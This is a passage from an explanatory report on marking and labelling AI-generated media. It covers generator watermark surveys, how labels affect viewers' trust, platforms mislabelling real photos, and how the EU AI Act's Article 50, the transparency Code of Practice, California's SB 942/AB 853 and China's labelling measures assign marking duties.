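The Nikon Z6III, which signed pictures without checking where they came from, supports part of this criticism. Apple's design also has limits. Developers quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone can still photograph a screen, and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Viewers must also trust one company's servers, whereas C2PA spreads trust across many signers. Gregory (2026) still welcomed the feature in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. His human rights organisation, WITNESS, has spent more than a decade asking for such a mode on every camera.

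TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) reported that iOS 27 would use SynthID, Google's watermark, for AI-altered pictures. To recognise everything an iPhone produces, a platform would therefore have to read SynthID and Apple's signature as well as C2PA manifests. It would have to check the signature before re-encoding the picture.

Apple's camera mode fits an argument by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. According to *Dream machine* (2026), he thinks platforms should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media" instead of chasing AI disclosure. That would help news agencies, but for years most genuine pictures will still come from phones and cameras that don't sign them.

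### How many generators mark their output

Platforms can read only the marks that generators add. In a 2025 survey, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators, chosen mainly from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store and the most popular models on Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, inspected the files, and read the documentation and any available code. They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, five of which marked only some of their images.

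The result depended on who ran the system. Eight of the ten companies that used their own models marked their images. So did six of the 15 services that used another company's model through a programming interface, and three of the 15 that offered others' models under their own brand. Two of the ten open models and demonstration apps on Hugging Face did as well. Some developers of open models supplied a default watermark, but the researchers could not find it in many products built on those models.

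Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on the image, but five of them let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription. The other four (8%) had a label that users could not remove.

The 38% is a share of systems, not images. ChatGPT and an app with a few thousand users each count once, so the share of AI images that had marks was probably higher. But the survey also found 31 systems that anyone could use to make an unmarked image.

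Newer counts cover the best-known generators, so they don't show whether the small apps have changed. Nine of the ten tools in the September 2026 test embedded a machine-readable mark in their files, similar to the eight in ten that the earlier survey found among companies with their own models. In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven appeared to have no dedicated detector. Only one of the existing detectors identified every image from its own company's generator.

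### How much a missing mark tells a viewer

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, of which 400 are AI-made. Generators marked 70% of those, or 280, and 80% of the marks survived, which leaves 224 posts with a readable mark. The other 176 AI posts have none, and neither do the 600 posts that people made without AI. An unmarked post therefore has about a 23% chance (176 ÷ 776) of being AI-made.

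The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of AI, given no mark = odds of AI beforehand × (1 − m × s)

Here m is the share of AI posts that generators mark and s is the share of marks that survive. Before checking for a mark, the odds that a post is AI-generated are 400 to 600, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1 − ms, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, gives odds of 0.29. A missing mark therefore lowers the probability that the post is AI-generated from 40% to 23%, which is useful but far from proof that it isn't.

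Now suppose the post comes from someone who uses only unmarked models, and 40% of this person's posts are AI-made. Then m is zero, the multiplier is 1, and the probability stays at 40%. The mark would be missing whether or not the post was AI-made, so its absence provides no evidence. A viewer who knows nothing about the source can't tell which of the two calculations applies.

Most viewers see labels rather than marks, so for them s is the chance that a mark leads to a visible label. If s is 61%, the overall rate in the September test, the 23% rises to 28%. Even if every mark produced a label, the figure would still be 17%, because 30% of the AI posts never had a mark.

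The average also doesn't show who leaves marks off. Suppose 40 of the 400 AI posts are deliberate deceptions that carry no marks, and the total number of surviving marks is still 224. Deceptions are 4% of all posts but 40 of the 776 unmarked ones, or 5.2%. A missing mark therefore makes a post less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake. If every honest user's AI posts kept their marks, only 6% of unmarked posts would be AI-made, and all of those would be deliberate deceptions.

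Real posts show signs of this selection. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues examined 500 of the public posts they had collected in August from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They had found 400 of them by searching for words connected with public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated content that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had a platform's AI label. With so few posts, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

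Labels were much more common on posts found with search terms such as "aigenerated", whose creators often advertise their use of AI. The researchers suggest that these creators may disclose more and remove fewer marks, or that the captions may influence the platforms' detectors. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers probably missed the most convincing deepfakes, because they counted a post only if they could see clear signs of generation.

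A platform that relies on creators to disclose has the same problem. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) described an unlabelled TikTok video of the White House in which a voice like Donald Trump's berated the Cabinet. More than 3 million people viewed it within days. In the August sample, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. Self-disclosure works for people who don't mind the label, but some honest users do. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled content received less engagement, so a shop that sells handmade candles with AI pictures has a commercial reason to leave the label off.

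### Whether labels make other posts seem true

Viewers may infer more from a missing label than they should. One version of this is the implied truth effect, in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items have one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted even after researchers had explained the labelling policy to participants. That research concerned warnings about disputed claims, but AI labels seem to have a similar effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that AI labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

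Labeling can mislead people even when it is accurate. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the same research suggests that labels can also reduce belief in true claims made with AI content. A charity that illustrates accurate vaccine advice with an AI image may therefore lose credibility. Meanwhile, a real photograph of an old riot, posted as if it were today's, correctly has no label. The label describes how the picture was made, but people may use it to judge whether the claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that one earlier experiment on image labels could not test either case, because all its images were AI-generated and misleading.

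The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested written content on a representative sample of UK adults and found that an AI label made the same information seem less accurate. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about who wrote it. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. People can apparently trust a labelled message less and still be persuaded by it. If so, labels may harm honest AI content less than the accuracy ratings suggest, but they may also do less to stop propaganda.

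Partial labelling may be worse than either none or nearly complete labelling. In one experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and told them that a person or an AI had written each. Participants trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture. A social feed is always a mixture, and Jakesch warned in Indicator's report that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust. No experiment cited here measured people's beliefs over months in a real feed, so the size of the effect outside surveys is unknown.

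### Real photographs labelled as AI

Platforms also label some human-made images as AI-made. Meta at first labelled images on Facebook and Instagram as made by AI whenever it found a relevant signal. Photographers complained that this mislabelled photos they had only edited in Photoshop, which adds Content Credentials automatically. The Verge reported that Meta then changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is harder to call false, but it gives viewers less information because it covers both a retouched wedding photo and a fabricated image of a riot.

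Phones cause the same confusion without any editing by the user. A modern phone combines several exposures, reduces noise and sharpens details, often with machine-learning models. Vít's Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes photos from Google's Pixel phones that appeared on X labeled as made with the help of AI, although the owners had only pressed the shutter. As in Young and colleagues' example of the edited news photograph, the platform reduces a detailed credential to a short label.

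*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) compared the policies of 40 platforms. Nine said they look for marks embedded in files, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal if their own work was mislabelled as AI-generated.

Some platforms have since separated strong from weak evidence. On Instagram, a post may have a visible "AI info" label or only the words "Likely made with AI" in its description. TikTok distinguishes labels that creators add from those it adds itself, and may tell viewers who tap on a label whether AI generated or modified the content. YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its internal detector, but not one that came from more reliable signals. This protects a photographer whom the detector has wrongly flagged, but it also lets someone who posts a convincing fake from an unmarked model remove the only label the video was likely to get.

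## What regulators require of providers, open models and platforms

For years AI companies and platforms decided for themselves what to mark and which marks to read. China, the EU and California have since made some of these practices compulsory. Their rules differ most over whether the duty extends beyond the company that runs the generator.

### Article 50 and its dates

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, even free of charge. Providers must mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take cost and the state of the art into account.

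These duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on that law in mid-June, less than seven weeks before the original deadline. Nobody has to go back and mark content generated before August. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is the lower figure, which Jarovsky notes also applies to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

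The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) narrow the marking duty. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them. Under the guidelines, providers do not have to mark source code (including comments), very short text such as captions, or standard editing. The Commission counts spelling corrections, noise reduction, format conversion, adding colour to a black-and-white picture and AI translation as standard editing. Summaries and face swaps do need a mark.

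Some providers mark more than this. Claude's watermark appears in translations, and its credential appears on files that Claude has only converted. Extra marks can do harm, as in Young and colleagues' example of the trivially edited news photograph, where EU law probably doesn't require the damaging credential. A provider could leave it off, but its software would first have to distinguish trivial edits from substantial ones.

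### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems, such as an app built on another company's model. Many member states were slow to prepare for this role. Only eight had notified the Commission of their contact point by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline was August 2025.

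The AI Office has begun to use its powers, though apparently not on marking. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), but these went to providers of general-purpose models, whose duties come from a different part of the Act than the marking rules. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A month earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

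Few marking cases could have started before December. Indicator and WITNESS found in August that seven of 13 large providers appeared to have no dedicated detector, but most of those providers could probably still rely on the grace period, which has since ended.

### What signatories of the Code promise

Providers can choose their own way to comply with Article 50(2) or sign the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published in June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can cite it when an authority asks how they comply. Other providers have to justify their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not prove compliance, but an authority may set a lower fine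 for a company that has carried out the Code's commitments.

For images, audio, video and text in a container such as a PDF or Word file, signatories must apply two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories may omit from passages shorter than 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva told Euractiv that the drafters had discussed that figure with major providers and that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts. A signatory may replace the two layers with a single method if it can show that the method performs at least as well. It may also keep fingerprints or logs of its output, but these are not enough by themselves.

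Signatories must try to preserve metadata marks on files that users feed into their systems, and may not offer or advertise tools for removing marks. Their terms of use must forbid tampering with metadata marks. For software under a free and open-source licence, a note in the documentation is enough.

Each signatory must also offer a detector for every kind of mark it uses. If the general public may see the content, the detector must be free for anyone to use. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but not regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. Signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, as Anthropic does. Users can ask for a signed copy of a result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check, so a newspaper could later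 show what the detector reported.

Before release and regularly afterwards, signatories must test their marks and detectors on varied content. They have to measure error rates after compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning. They must also assess deliberate removal and copying. However, Bontcheva and colleagues set no minimum score for passing. Until the EU recognises a common benchmark, providers use internal tests and industry practice, and bringing in outside experts is optional. An authority can ask for the documentation and access to the system. As with C2PA's conformance programme, most of the evidence comes from the company being assessed.

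The lack of a pass mark is understandable, since translation removes today's text watermarks and no image watermark in the WARP tests survived every attack. A fixed threshold would have been either impossible to meet or too low to mean much. But without one, compliance depends mostly on the meaning of "technically feasible", and two providers could report very different error rates and both claim to comply.

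### One detector for many providers

Someone with a picture of unknown origin has to guess which company's detector to try. Signatories must therefore make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, but they can choose how. They could adopt a standard way for one service to pass a query to many detectors, add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that identifies the detector to use, or run a shared detector as a group that any other signatory may join.

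A service that queries every detector accumulates their false alarms, so 20 detectors at 1% each could wrongly flag about 18% of human-written texts. A signpost avoids most of these false alarms by pointing the checker to a single detector. If someone removes the signpost, the checker again doesn't know which detector to run. A forged signpost should do little harm by itself, because the detector it points to must still find the real watermark.

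Signatory providers that replace a detector must also ensure the new one still detects content marked under the old one, even if the old watermark key has leaked and forgers can use it. This conflicts with good practice after a leak. Bontcheva and colleagues require tests for forged marks but offer no rule for this case.

### Signing keys on users' machines

Signatories must sign and timestamp their metadata and keep the signing key secret, except where they can't handle the key securely. The Code's example is local deployment, meaning software that runs on the user's own machine.

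The exception covers the secrecy of the key, but the signatory still has to sign, so a desktop image generator may attach a signature whose key the user can copy. This is tolerable for an ordinary "made with AI" label because few people gain by forging one. It is more dangerous if the provider uses the same certificate for its desktop program and its hosted service, since a key taken from one laptop could then sign files that appear to come from the provider's servers. The Code does not require separate certificates, but a careful provider would use them anyway, which would let a checking tool treat the local signatures with more caution.

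The Code also has no procedure for a stolen key, such as how soon to revoke the certificate or which revocation date to set. Its timestamp rule is loose too. Signatories must record the time on systems where time information is available, and on a literal reading a computer's own clock would do. C2PA, by contrast, does not accept the signer's own record of the time. A file could therefore comply with the Code but lack an independent timestamp, the one thing that would protect it after a key theft.

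### From marks in the weights to encouragement

The first draft of the Code, which the Commission published in December 2025, asked developers of open-weight models to encode marks in the weights. The final text only encourages model developers to do this and to provide a detector before release, so that companies building on the model can comply more easily.

One likely reason is that marks in the weights of text models fade when people fine-tune the model, and the European Commission states in its guidelines that providers need not adopt research that is still experimental. The change also fits the structure of the Act, because Article 50 applies to AI systems, and a set of weights is only one component of a system.

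The Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50. Under the guidelines, someone who publishes a free image generator that people can install and use therefore has the same marking duty as OpenAI. The duty doesn't apply to someone who publishes only a model, a dataset or a software library for others to build on.

A laboratory that puts the weights of an image model online owes nothing under Article 50(2). A company that builds an app around the weights becomes a provider and must mark the app's pictures and offer a detector. Volunteers who write a free desktop program for the same model are providers too, but their users can delete the marking step. If an enthusiast runs the weights with their own short script, no company is involved after the laboratory, so nobody adds a mark.

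The enthusiast might technically be a provider, because the Commission treats an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as one, and the Act's exemption for personal activity covers only people's duties as users. But no authority is likely to learn what somebody runs at home. The gap is therefore widest for the people who could most easily remove a mark, and it would remain fairly wide even if the laboratory had marked the weights.

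The Act's one other route to marking is its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable class. Developers of these models must reduce the risks they create, and the Commission says this may include marking at model level "where appropriate". An open-weight developer could fall under these rules, but most image models that people run at home are too small or too specialised to qualify.

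### Platforms that only host content

A platform that shows other people's posts has no duty under Article 50 to keep or read the marks on them. The Commission says that hosts and broadcasters that only pass content on are neither responsible nor liable under the Act, though it "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. The Code also only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata. A platform that deletes the Content Credential from every upload, as all eight platforms did in the Washington Post's test, therefore breaches neither Article 50 nor the Code.

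A platform that runs its own generator is a provider for that generator's output. Meta must therefore mark pictures made with Meta AI, wherever they end up, but it does not have to mark a ChatGPT picture posted on Instagram.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate from disinformation. The Commission points out that provenance marks can help them do so. A regulator therefore has grounds to ask why a platform ignores the marks, but the platform may argue that it manages the risk in another way. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told POLITICO that providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible, according to Uuk.

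### Who signed

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cohere. Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs (which makes the FLUX image models), all known for open-weight models, also signed. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents Meta's decision as a continuation of the labelling it began in 2024.

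It is harder to tell what those three promised for their downloadable models. A developer may sign for a model as well as for a system, and the commitments then apply to the model "as appropriate". The public list doesn't show which of the two a company signed for. If Black Forest Labs signed only for its hosted service, its commitments don't cover the copies of FLUX that people download.

The list contains none of the leading Chinese open-weight developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are missing, as are Tencent and ByteDance, the founder of TikTok. Alibaba's Qwen and Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo are among the most popular open text and video models. Several Western companies are missing too, among them Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Stability AI, xAI, Adobe, Amazon and Apple.

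Companies that haven't signed may still mark their output. Adobe helped to found C2PA, and any of these companies that offers a generator in the EU must comply with Article 50 whether or not it signs. For a company that offers only weights, signing would be one of the few ways to take on a marking duty, so the absence of the Chinese developers matters more than Adobe's.

### California and China

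California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer a free detector and embed a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also give users the option of a visible label. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in 2024. A second law, AB 853, signed in October 2025, moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect.

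AB 853 also covers the two groups that Article 50 leaves out. From January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows an established standard, and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly strip this data if keeping it is technically feasible. Sites that offer the code or weights of generative systems for download may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must also offer provenance marks.

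China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content came earlier. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect that September along with a compulsory technical standard. Services must put visible labels on content that could confuse the public, and write the provider's name or code and a content number into the file's metadata. Platforms must check that metadata. If they find a mark, they label the post as AI-generated. If they find none, they label it as possibly AI-generated when the user declares AI use, and as suspected AI-generated when they detect other traces.

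| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators covered | Any system on the EU market, with exceptions | More than 1 million monthly users | Services offered to the public in China |
| Plain text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Machine-readable; two layers for most content under the Code | Provider, version, time and identifier | Metadata; watermarks optional |
| Platforms that host posts | Encouragement only | Must detect, show and not knowingly strip standard marks, from 2027 | Must check metadata and label posts |
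| Sites that host models | No duty | May not knowingly offer unmarked systems, from 2027 | No specific duty |

China's system relies on metadata, the mark that is most easily lost, and partly makes up for this by giving platforms three grades of label. The rules apply to services inside China. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights for people abroad to download is not running such a service, so the rules don't require its model to mark images generated there.

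California's law comes closest to covering open-weight models. But its rule for model-hosting sites depends on what a site knows, and Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models. Read strictly, the rule would require a site to remove most open image models, because the mark is usually added by the surrounding software rather than the model itself. Read leniently, it would let a site keep them all until somebody complained about a particular file. Even the strict reading would not affect copies on people's own computers or on sites that ignore California law.

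SB 942 has a similar limit. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the marks must revoke its licence within 96 hours. This works if the licensee gets the model through the provider's servers, but a licensee that has the weights can still run the model after losing the right to use it.

### Objections from developers, rights groups and critics of the technology

Open-source developers object to the burden. A volunteer who maintains a free image program in the EU needs two kinds of mark, a detector, test results and a description of how it all complies. Under the Code, however, small providers may follow simpler procedures, anyone may use another party's marks and detector, and publishing a specification that lets others build a detector counts as providing one. C2PA's open-source tools already cover the metadata.

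The watermarking duty is harder for a volunteer to meet, because anyone can read the program that adds the mark and learn how to add it to a real photograph. A detector that runs on anyone's computer also makes the mark easier to remove. A volunteer who complies fully might therefore produce a watermark that proves little. The better argument for the duty is that most people who install such a program will not change the default.

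WITNESS, the human rights organisation, has warned for years that records of origin could expose people who film abuses. It argues that provenance should show how media was made without revealing who made it. The Commission likewise says in its guidelines that marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that marking and detection should not involve information about the creator. The Code bars privacy-sensitive information from the basic metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. A detector must delete a file immediately after checking it.

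These rules reduce the risk but do not remove it. California's unique identifier doesn't name anyone, but a provider that kept account records could match it to a user. A witness who uploads a leaked picture to a detector has to trust the company to delete it. The Code encourages, but does not require, methods in which the user sends only data computed from the file that nobody could use to reconstruct the file's meaning. The concern is more immediate in China because the metadata carries a content number, users generally register under their real names, and a service that supplies unlabelled content at a user's request must keep records for at least six months. A mark that records only that the content is AI-made would better protect an author who needs to stay anonymous.

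The third complaint is that the rules promise more than marks can deliver. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". A provider can comply fully with Article 50(2), and a person who receives the picture in a group chat still won't learn that it is AI-generated. The Act requires that people get clear information no later than when they are first exposed to the content. But for marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens a detector to check, so a person who never checks doesn't count as exposed.

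The Commission's defenders can fairly reply that Article 50(2) was never meant to inform viewers on its own. Under Article 50(4), companies and other professional users must visibly label deepfakes, and the hidden marks help platforms and journalists find those that nobody labelled. But private individuals who post deepfakes for personal reasons are exempt from the labelling duty, and the Act does not require hosting platforms to look for the hidden mark. A convincing deepfake that someone makes for fun can therefore reach a million people without any of them learning that it is fake, and without anyone breaching the AI Act.
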